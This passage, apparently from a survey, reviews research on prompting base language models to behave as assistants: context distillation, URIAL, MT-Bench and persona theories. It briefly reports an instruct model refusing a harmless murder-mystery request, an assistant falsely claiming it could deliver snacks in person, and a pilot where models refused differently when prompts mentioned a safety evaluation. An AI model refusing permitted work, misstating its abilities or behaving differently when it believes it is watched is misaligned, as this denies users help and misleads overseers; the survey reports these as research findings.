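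$$\sum_{v}p_0(v\mid C,x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid C,x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})},$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and *x*₍<*t*₎ is the text so far. Suppose that after some question the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7, "Yes" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, while the unprompted model gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.63. If training moves the unprompted probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two distributions are identical.

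In practice the procedure went like this:

1. Take a sample of text, half of the time from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question site Stack Exchange, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer.
2. Put the 14 conversations and a new "Human:" label in front of it.
3. Run the 52-billion-weight model and store the 50 highest probabilities at each position, treating all other tokens as a single 51st option.
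4. Fine-tune a model on the same samples without the prompt, so that its probabilities match the stored ones.

Distilling a prompt into a model doesn't require anyone to write or rate answers, but it changes the weights, so the result is no longer a base model. On many of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as a prompted one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which larger models tend to do worse, distillation slightly improved the largest models. Contractors preferred models with the real prompt about 53% of the time. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt text shrank considerably when the researchers put a couple of conversations before the test question. The results for small models are harder to interpret because models of every size learned from the largest model's stored probabilities, so a small model was imitating a much more capable one as well as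 absorbing the prompt.

### What the labels do on their own

Markup alone may change how a base model behaves. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, a study of making base models act as assistants by prompt alone (in-context alignment), Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) put the question "Who are you?" to the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Given only the question, the model added more questions and then wrote as a woman in her twenties trying to work out what she wants. When they wrapped the question in the tags of ChatML, a chat template, the model answered "I am the assistant of the user." When they also added a system prompt describing a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, the model described itself that way.

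A model could produce the last answer mostly by copying, since it restates the system prompt's sentence in the first person. A larger experiment in the same paper separates the parts of the prompt more carefully. GPT-4o rated replies to 100 ordinary requests and 100 that tested safety, on a scale up to 5. The labels here were the headings "Query" and "Answer", and the three worked examples came from URIAL, a fixed prompt published with *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

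| Prompt | Helpfulness (7 billion weights) | Safety (7 billion) | Average of all six ratings (7 billion) | Average of all six ratings (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.61 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| Labels | 2.68 | 1.47 | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Labels and system prompt | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Labels, system prompt and three examples | 4.05 | 4.97 | 4.19 | 4.83 |

Labels alone made the small model more helpful but less safe. This may be because labels mainly get the model to answer the request, and answering a harmful request is worse than producing a rambling list of further questions. The system prompt and the examples then affect what sort of answer it gives. The examples mattered most, since every set-up that included them, at any model size, scored higher than every set-up without them.

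The 70-billion-weight model did badly with the system prompt but no labels. It averaged 1.74, lower than with the bare request, and its replies were about a twelfth as long as when it had the labels too. Perhaps a description and a question look like a complete page when nothing shows that an answer should follow. But the two smaller models did reasonably well with the same prompt, averaging 3.10 and 3.56, so this can't be the whole explanation.

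### Writing the user's turn

The ChatML answers look neat because Huang and colleagues cut them off at the closing tag. A base model has learned to predict both speakers, so it did not stop by itself. The HHH prompt makes the model more likely to continue into the human's turn, because almost every "Assistant:" turn in the prompt is followed by a "Human:" turn. This is why "Human:" works as a stop string.

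This tendency nearly spoiled the toxicity test. When the models were free to continue past the completed sentence, they often wrote the user's response as well, usually something like "Thanks! This looks great!" The toxicity detector scored the whole passage, and these thanks lowered the average score by more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues therefore blocked the model from producing the "Human:" label or the row of dashes. Invented user responses can also skew measurements of the tone, length or quality of a base model's replies if they are left in.

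### Who is the assistant?

A transcript can set the format of a conversation without determining who is speaking. In the influential essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus treats the network as a simulator and the characters in its text as things it simulates. In course slides on the history of the idea, Lambert describes how Scott Alexander took it up in January 2023. In Alexander's account, further training makes a simulator of many characters simulate only one, the HHH assistant.

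Murray Shanahan and colleagues described much the same thing as role play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) write in *The Assistant Axis* that a model plays a character by predicting what that character might say. The two views differ mostly in emphasis. Both imply that an assistant's claim to be worried in a transcript is first of all a fact about the character, as it would be in a novel, and that different opening text should produce a different character from the same weights.

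The persona selection model, from Marks and colleagues, is a more specific version. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this view, the network has no aims of its own and only predicts what the Assistant would probably do. A base model hasn't had the later training, so the prompt alone must select the character. Marks and colleagues consider the theory useful but are unsure how complete it is.

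It is hard for a prompt to select a character that barely exists. The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) traces the history of the HHH assistant and argues that its creators left it badly underspecified. As one reader commented, the character began with very little in it, and people's remarks about language models later filled in some of the gaps. The 2021 prompt largely supports this. It describes the assistant's manners at length but omits who built the assistant, whether it can go online and whether it remembers earlier conversations. When the person asks about an election in Bangladesh, the assistant replies as a modest human would, saying that its memory is "a bit hazy".

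Askell and colleagues had a related worry that a prompt would produce an honest-seeming imitation of somebody else, rather than a model that was honest about its own abilities. Their example is an assistant that implies it can book a flight. A travel agent can do that, so a model imitating one may well offer to unless the prompt rules it out. Further training hasn't entirely removed the problem. According to Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model, Claude once told the company's staff it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie".

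They had two other doubts about prompts. A prompted model may only blend what is in its training text, and so never do better than the best of it. Prompting may also work poorly on models that have since been trained in other ways, such as by reinforcement learning.

In the discussion of the essay, Richard Ngo questioned whether the underspecification was special, since people also start from thin descriptions of themselves, such as "I'm polite", and work out the details over time. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their assistants should behave. That helps with instruct models, but a base model has only the prompt to go on. In *alignment fine tuning is character writing*, a writer reports that a short description was not enough for a model to play a character from the writer's own story, but the full text of the story worked very well. The writer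 also claims that a base model given a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes. This evidence comes from one person's informal trial, though it fits the large effect of worked examples in Huang and colleagues' ratings.

### Two tests on base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to the assistant. They had instruct models answer a fixed set of questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the internal vectors for each role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. Subtracting the average over the roles from the default vector gives a direction that they call the Assistant Axis. They took this direction from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the internal vectors of the corresponding base models while the base models completed openings such as "My job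 is to".

The base models mostly responded by writing as helpful people. Supportive and professional jobs such as therapist and consultant became more common, and mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose became rarer. After "I would describe myself as", words like "friendly" and "kind" became more frequent. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the trained Assistant inherits most of this direction from helpful human characters in pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

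This supports the idea that further training builds on characters the base model already has. It is weaker evidence about prompting, because the experiment used no transcript and "My job is to" is something people write about themselves. The main dimensions along which characters differ were also nearly identical in the base and instruct versions of Gemma, but the base model was reading text the instruct model had written. The base model can evidently tell these characters apart when it reads them, but this result doesn't show that it can write them on request.

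In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on thousands of short stories about people, without a chat template. In some stories, a helpful character who is told not to do something starts talking about bees. In others, a contrasting character, such as a dismissive one, responds to the same words by talking about crows. (A second set of stories swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.) The tuned model then received either the HHH prompt from 2021 or a prompt introducing Fred, an irritable friend who would rather watch television than answer questions.

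Under the HHH prompt, the assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk more often than the rival's, for all five kinds of rival. Fred leaned towards the quirks of the sarcastic and dismissive characters instead. Neither prompt included anything about quirks, so the model must have linked each quirk to a type of person and then applied it to the character in the prompt. This is a controlled version of what may have happened with harm avoidance, where a trait came with a character without anyone demonstrating it. The stories contained only humans, while the assistant in the HHH prompt is introduced as an AI, so similar manners seem to have been enough for the model to carry a quirk over.

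The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary base models. The model had just learned the quirks from thousands of stories, and mixing those stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data made the effect much weaker. The quirks also rarely appeared in the first reply of a conversation.

The persona selection model has trouble explaining one aspect of these results. Hardly anyone in ordinary text talks about bees when told not to do something, so the language model can't have selected an existing character with that trait. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model instead matches internal states. If its state in a conversation resembles its state at the same point in a story, it continues in the same way. This resemblance is a matter of degree. In an instruct model trained on such stories, system prompts that added a rival character's habits one by one (sarcasm, numbered lists,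 a closing sentence in French) made the rival's quirk progressively more common overall. On this account, a prompt describes a character who takes on traits of the most similar people the model has read about, rather than selecting one from a fixed set.

### Transcripts of earlier assistants

The 2021 models had almost no real AI assistants to imitate. Their pretraining data was mostly web pages and books, with smaller amounts of film scripts and chat logs from Ubuntu support channels. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of conversations with AI systems online, and newer base models train on web pages that contain them. These models should therefore need less prompting to continue a transcript with an AI assistant in it, and the assistant they imitate may be a particular product.

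So far the evidence for this is informal. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, janus claims that earlier language models influence later ones through the pretraining data more deeply than any particular discussion of AI does. As a thought experiment, janus imagines base models that take on the role of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, whenever they act as chatbots.

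Another commenter, evhub, thinks that text about misbehaving AI might shift the balance between a "good" and a "bad" persona by a couple of bits, and that later training overwhelms the shift. The second point doesn't apply to a base model, which has had no later training. A shift of two bits changes the odds by a factor of four, which a long prompt could easily outweigh but a pair of speaker labels alone might not.

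The change also makes newer experiments harder to interpret. If a recent base model acts like an assistant after a few labels, it may have inferred a helpful character from human writing in general, or it may be imitating ChatGPT. The 2021 results can't be imitations of ChatGPT. The therapists and consultants in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' experiment are also slight evidence against imitation, since both base models date from 2024. But the HHH prompt has been on a public website for years, and researchers have quoted it in their papers, so when DeepSeek-V3.1 Base continues it, the model could be continuing a text from its training data.

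## How close does a prompted base model come to a trained assistant?

In two early comparisons, trained assistants clearly beat prompted base models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors compare answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3, both with 175 billion weights. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when GPT-3 received only the request, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received a few-shot prompt. The prompt roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights did better than the prompted GPT-3.

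The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because most of the requests came from people who had typed them into earlier InstructGPT models and so phrased them as plain instructions. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those whose answers and ratings had shaped it, so the preference doesn't seem to come from judges favouring a model they had helped train.

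Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind built an assistant by prompting Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, with a handwritten conversation between a "User" and an "Agent" (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Another version of the conversation let the model look things up without further training, by adding turns labelled "Search Query" and "Search Result". If the model gave "Search Query" a higher probability than "Agent" as the next label, it wrote a query, and the software ran a Google search and pasted the result into the transcript.

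They then trained this prompted model on human judgements to make Sparrow, which raters preferred. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with the prompted model. Raters judged 78% of the answers it gave with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, also a significant improvement. The prompted Chinchilla seldom wrote harmful text unless users provoked it, but it often broke the rules on helpfulness and correctness, which forbid, for example, claiming to have a body. Sparrow kept the handwritten conversation in its prompt, so the comparison measures what training adds to a prompt.

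### What fine-tuning changes, token by token

Training clearly helps, but these comparisons don't reveal what it changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* looked for the answer in individual tokens:

1. An instruct model answers a question by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and the instruct model's answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
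3. The researchers note where the base model ranks the token that the instruct model chose.

Across 1,000 questions, the base model Llama 2 7B ranked first the same token that its chat version chose at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Where the models disagreed strongly, the chat model's token was often a word like "Thank", "However", "cannot" or "Remember". Names and facts mostly came at positions where the models agreed. They disagreed most at the start of an answer.

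In one example, the models predict the word after "two American comic book" in an answer about the creators of Superman. The chat model gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model gives "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. The two models would choose different words here, but the difference is unimportant.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model predicts each token from the instruct model's answer up to that point. An answer is likely to follow "Thank you for asking! The", but a base model working alone has to produce those words first. In a 200-token answer, agreement at 77.7% of positions still leaves about 45 where the base model would have chosen a different token under greedy decoding. The percentages also weight all tokens equally, although whether an answer to a dangerous request begins with "I can"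 or "I cannot" matters more than the next hundred words.

### Three examples in the right style

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering, a prompt might supply that manner instead. The same paper's prompt, URIAL (short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), is 1,011 tokens long, and its word count is about a seventh of the HHH prompt's. It begins with rules for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers. One answer lists types of renewable energy, another explains how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third declines to help torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits, and a closing summary or offer of more help.

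GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average of the six ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | Labels only | URIAL | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

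With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their own instruct versions. When people compared Mistral with URIAL to its instruct version on 100 requests, they called 71% of the comparisons ties, preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20%, and preferred the instruct version in 9%.

GPT-4's ratings deserve some suspicion. When asked for a creative twist in a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B with URIAL gave ten ideas. In five of them, the only twist is that the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave this answer full marks on all five of its scales. The instruct version did worse because it refused, on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause harm. If GPT-4 favours friendly, well-organised lists, it will tend to rate URIAL highly because URIAL's prompt demonstrates them.

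Many people took URIAL as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000 examples and getting surprisingly good answers. URIAL's prompt is too small to teach a model much beyond format. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt's 1,011 tokens can carry at most about 2 kilobytes of information, while the weights of the 7-billion-weight model take up about 14 gigabytes.

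### The second question in a conversation

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models, using a different test, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions in eight areas, such as coding, writing and role play, and each question has a follow-up in the same conversation. GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10.

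| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, instruct | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the instruct version only on the first turn, and only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which the original study had used. With the other models, it trailed by 0.5 to 1.5 points on the first turn and usually by more on the second. With GPT-4-Base, it trailed by four points on the second turn.

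On humanities questions, averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base with URIAL scored 5.93, while Llama 2 7B scored 8.08 with the same prompt. It is hard to believe that Llama 2 7B had learned more about the humanities, so a lack of knowledge can't explain such low scores. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the second-turn scores are low because all of URIAL's demonstrations end after one answer. This fits the original study's example of a longer conversation, about a Bloody Mary, in which Llama 2 7B opened three of its four replies with "Hello!", as though each were the first.

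Part of the gap on newer models comes from better instruct models. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.10 with URIAL and by 1.59 for the instruct version. On URIAL's project page, the Allen Institute for AI also recommends using the method to compare base models before anyone has tuned them. The Llama results complicate that use, because Llama 3 was a stronger base model than Llama 2 by most measures, yet its average over the two turns with URIAL was lower.

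### The part that comes from decoding

URIAL's MT-Bench scores come from greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.15 (the original study's own ratings used 1.1). With the MT-Bench settings and no demonstrations, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. The decoding settings alone could therefore produce much of what looked like the effect of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings, the base model's score without demonstrations changed a lot, mostly with temperature. With URIAL, its score was stable except at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. The instruct version did about equally well at every setting.

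A likely reason is that fine-tuning moves probability away from bad tokens, so the sampling method hardly matters. Suppose that at each position, a base model gives a total probability of 1% to tokens that would derail the answer. Over 200 tokens, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If fine-tuning reduces the 1% to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 82%. Greedy decoding gets a similar benefit without training by always choosing the most likely token.

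Demonstrations can help more than the small gap between 6.61 and 7.00 suggests. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge model compare answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. On this test, Mistral 7B v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons with no demonstrations, 12.0% with one and 12.5% with three. The demonstrations came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by a stronger model. How much demonstrations help therefore depends heavily on the test, even with the model and the decoding parameters fixed.

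URIAL's rules made little difference to MT-Bench scores, with or without demonstrations, but a system prompt helped considerably in Huang and colleagues' ratings. The two studies used different models and tests, and Huang and colleagues also rated safety, where rules about harmful content should matter most.

### Questions with the wrong answers

Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm in classification. In an assistant prompt, however, mismatched answers can ruin the results. Zhao and colleagues tested this with URIAL's three demonstrations, and again with three more selected by a search. The table gives first-turn scores on MT-Bench.

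| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, three | Llama 3.1 8B, three | Mistral 7B v0.2, six | Llama 3.1 8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
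| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With six demonstrations and the answers shuffled among the questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.13, far below its score with no demonstrations. The Bayesian account predicts roughly this, because in a document where a question about cooking gets an answer about arithmetic, the next answer is likely to be off topic too. A film review with a wrong label is less misleading, because "positive" and "negative" are still the only possible answers and the review itself points to one of them.

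With three demonstrations, showing only the answers worked about as well as showing both questions and answers. Three demonstrations seem to mostly convey what a good answer looks like, which a model can learn from the answers alone. Showing only the questions hurt performance, perhaps because the prompt then looks like a list of questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave such a prompt to Mistral's instruct version, it sometimes answered every question in the list, and its score fell to 4.29.

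The overall pattern in the table is more reliable than the details. Moving the answers around hurt Llama much more with six demonstrations than with three, but Mistral did slightly better with six. With random answers from other categories, the opposite happened. Each cell depends on a few particular questions and answers, so some of these differences are probably due to which ones were chosen.

### More demonstrations and better ones

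Base models with long context windows can fit far more than three demonstrations in a prompt. Mistral 7B v0.2 has room for about 50 from SkillMix, and Llama 3.1 8B for more than 200. First-turn scores rose as Zhao and colleagues went from 3 to 10 to 20 random demonstrations, but there was no clear benefit beyond 30, and Llama got slightly worse beyond 100. In tasks like translation and classification, by contrast, adding demonstrations often keeps helping even when there are already many.

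The difference makes sense if the demonstrations mainly show the model what style to answer in. A few are enough for that, whereas each new translation pair can contain a word or construction that the earlier ones lacked. Zhao and colleagues similarly conjecture that a model can infer the style from its prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to benefit from many examples.

Choosing the demonstrations carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, then repeated the search among fewer candidates for a fifth and a sixth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth demonstration and 7.81 with all six, compared with 8.27 for the instruct version. For Mistral, it rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the fourth and then fell to 7.43.

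These gains are probably overstated, because the search picked demonstrations by their scores on the same questions used to measure the gains. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search didn't use, the fourth demonstration raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Demonstrations found with Mistral also transferred poorly to other base models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 8.28 with URIAL alone, and 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 with one, two and three of them added. A search like this takes hundreds of benchmark runs, and the demonstrations it finds may help only one model.

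Second-turn scores were easier to improve. Random single-turn demonstrations had lowered them, eventually below the score with no demonstrations, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each demonstration. For Llama 3.1 8B, extending URIAL's three examples this way raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three two-turn examples from SkillMix to the original prompt, with a line separating them from the single-turn examples, raised it to 6.71 and closed a little over half of the gap to the instruct version. For Mistral, the same prompt closed a little under half of the gap. Six two-turn examples from SkillMix worked no better than three.

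### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Companies train instruct models on far more data than a prompt can hold, so comparing these models with URIAL doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by using the same SkillMix examples both as demonstrations and for instruction fine-tuning.

For Mistral 7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly identical first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving with more data. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score that prompting reached with 20 or 30. Someone with a few dozen good examples and a single question to answer therefore loses little by prompting instead of fine-tuning, and may even get better results. Both methods did significantly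 worse with examples from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality dataset.

On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and it improved with more data even though SkillMix has no follow-up questions. Training on these single-turn examples helped the model with longer conversations, while putting them in a prompt made it worse at them. Prompting can also hurt models that are already instruction-tuned. When Zhao and colleagues put URIAL in front of Mistral's instruct version, its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. The example conversations in these prompts stop after one answer, which gives the model evidence that the current one should too.

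Changes in next-token probabilities may help explain why the methods differ. On 25 SkillMix answers, URIAL changed Mistral's probabilities a lot for the first few tokens and then hardly at all. Once an answer is under way, the base model can tell from the answer so far what kind of text it is continuing, so the demonstrations add little. Fine-tuning on just three examples changed the probabilities more, and the change persisted throughout the answer.

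### Imitating a particular assistant

A base model can come much closer to an instruct model when the prompt describes what the answer should contain. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tried to make base models reproduce the answers of their instruct versions. They used 434 questions on controversial topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended ones, such as why parrots can talk.

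The most successful prompt in the study gave the base model hints about the answer. For each question, GPT-4 summarized the instruct model's answer in two or three sentences. The prompt contained URIAL's three questions, each with its summary and the instruct model's full answer, followed by the new question with only its summary. The base model then had to write the full answer.

Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one answer has 60 stems, the other has 50 and they share 28, the similarity is 28/82, or 0.34. Two answers from the same instruct model to the same question are only about this similar, so this level of similarity is the natural standard for a good imitation. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, using the most similar of five base model samples.

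| What is compared with the chat model's answer | Controversial questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with URIAL | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Base model with URIAL's questions and the chat model's answers to them | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Base model with summaries as well | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Other answers from the chat model | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On the open-ended questions, the base model's answers were almost as similar to the chat model's answers as those were to each other. With Mistral 7B, the base model matched this standard on the controversial questions and exceeded it on the others. Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selects useful answers that the base model could already give, which they count as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

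The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five samples against an average pair of answers from the chat model. The average sample from the base model with summaries scored 0.25 and 0.28. GPT-4 also rated the base model's answers lower for helpfulness, at 4.38 and 4.60 against 4.78 and 4.94 for the chat model, and the gap in depth was larger.

Lake and colleagues also found that a single answer from the chat model tends to combine points that the base model spreads over several answers. When they asked what to take for a cold, one sample from the base model recommended a hot bath and rest, another named painkillers, a third warned against antibiotics, and a fourth was a block of data in a programming format. The chat model covered nearly all the useful points in one reply. So a base model may have everything needed for a good answer but be unlikely to combine it in one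 attempt.

### Having an ability and using it

The findings of Lake and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are compatible because the two groups tested different things. Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model can produce an instruct model's answer when given a good enough hint. The summaries in their prompt come from the instruct model's own answers, so the prompt couldn't replace an instruct model. Zhao and colleagues measured how good a base model's answers are on average when every question gets the same prompt.

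The hints also make it harder to tell whether an ability comes from the base model or the prompt. Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out an ability, the model has it. That is reasonable for a prompt like URIAL, which contains nothing about parrots. But a summary of an answer about parrots shows the model what to include, and choosing what to include may be part of what fine-tuning teaches. The base model still has to fill in the details, so the result is evidence that it has the relevant facts and can write in the right style, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the content itself.

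Testing two 7-billion-weight models on questions with many good answers also favours prompting. Prompted base models fall further behind on questions whose answers are either right or wrong. On MT-Bench's maths questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.25 with URIAL and its instruct version scored 6.50, while on the humanities questions they scored 9.00 and 9.80. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar split by isolating the superficial part of what an instruct model had learned and adding it to the base model. This made the base model safer and less toxic, but left a gap on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that fine-tuned models keep improving at maths, coding and multi-step questions as a power law in the number of examples. They call the hypothesis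 an over-simplification at best.

Whether such results refute the hypothesis depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's central terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", have no precise definition. Some critics assume that a model with an ability should need very few examples to show it, so they count performance that keeps improving with more examples as evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who thinks abilities can be hard to bring out would disagree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) agrees that the base model determines most of what the final model can do and that later training draws this out, but it rejects the hypothesis because later training does much more than adjust style. This seems the better reading of the evidence,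 since URIAL and the summaries show that a base model can produce much of an assistant's behaviour, while the maths scores show that a short prompt doesn't bring out all of it.

### Refusals, long conversations and tools

Neither study tested safety. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print replaces the refusal with instructions for deep-frying a turkey. The original study provides some evidence from 200 harmful requests, where the results depended on the model and the number of demonstrations. Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 for safety with three demonstrations and 4.97 with eight, while its chat version scored 5.00. Those requests came one at a time, without the sustained pressure that people put on Sparrow.

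*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran a 20-item pilot that gave the same prompts to the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B and had another model classify the answers. The instruct version refused more often, by 19 to 34 percentage points depending on how the prompt described the situation, and complied in harmful ways less often, by 13 to 23 points. The instruct version refused most when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, but the base version did the opposite, refusing more when the prompt described real use. The pilot measures the effect of training but doesn't show whether demonstrations of refusing could have made up the difference.

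Long conversations are largely untested, since MT-Bench stops after two turns. Tool use and multi-step tasks, where an assistant has to act on results and recover from its own errors, are also largely untested. Chinchilla's search turns show that a transcript can give a base model access to a tool, but deciding when to run a single search is much simpler than completing a long task. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* says that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

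Researchers have also been slow to test in-context alignment on newer base models. *Take Off the Training Wheels* (2025), a follow-up that compares prompted base models with their instruct versions, still uses Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Results from newer models would be harder to interpret, because their pretraining data may contain the output of earlier assistants. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model than Llama or Mistral.

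## How much do results move when only order or layout changes?

URIAL's demonstrations always come in the same order, under the same headings. Shuffling the demonstrations or putting the headings in capitals wouldn't change what the prompt means. A base model's score often depends on such choices, though it shouldn't, and the difference can be larger than the gap between two models that a benchmark is supposed to compare.

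### Four film reviews in 24 orders

Four demonstrations can appear in 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 with the same four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 base models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Each demonstration had the form "Review: … Sentiment: positive", and the label with the higher probability counted as the model's answer. Some orders gave above 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With a good order, the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 exceeded 90%, about the same accuracy as a model trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews.

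The main experiment covered eleven classification datasets. For each one, the researchers ran most models 120 times, using five sets of demonstrations in 24 orders each. They used only two sets in 12 orders for the largest GPT-3 because it was expensive to run. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation on two of the datasets, along with the average for the four best orders, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

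| Model | Film reviews, all orders | Film reviews, best four | Subjective or objective sentence, all orders | Subjective or objective sentence, best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 86.1 | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 89.8 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 94.7 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 81.1 |

Order hardly affected the largest model on film reviews, but it still mattered when the same model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. A small standard deviation can also reflect poor accuracy, as it did for the 2.7-billion-weight model, which was close to guessing on the second task with almost every order. These figures include the effect of changing the demonstrations, so they overstate the effect of order alone. Adding demonstrations raised the GPT-2 models' accuracy, but large differences between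 orders remained.

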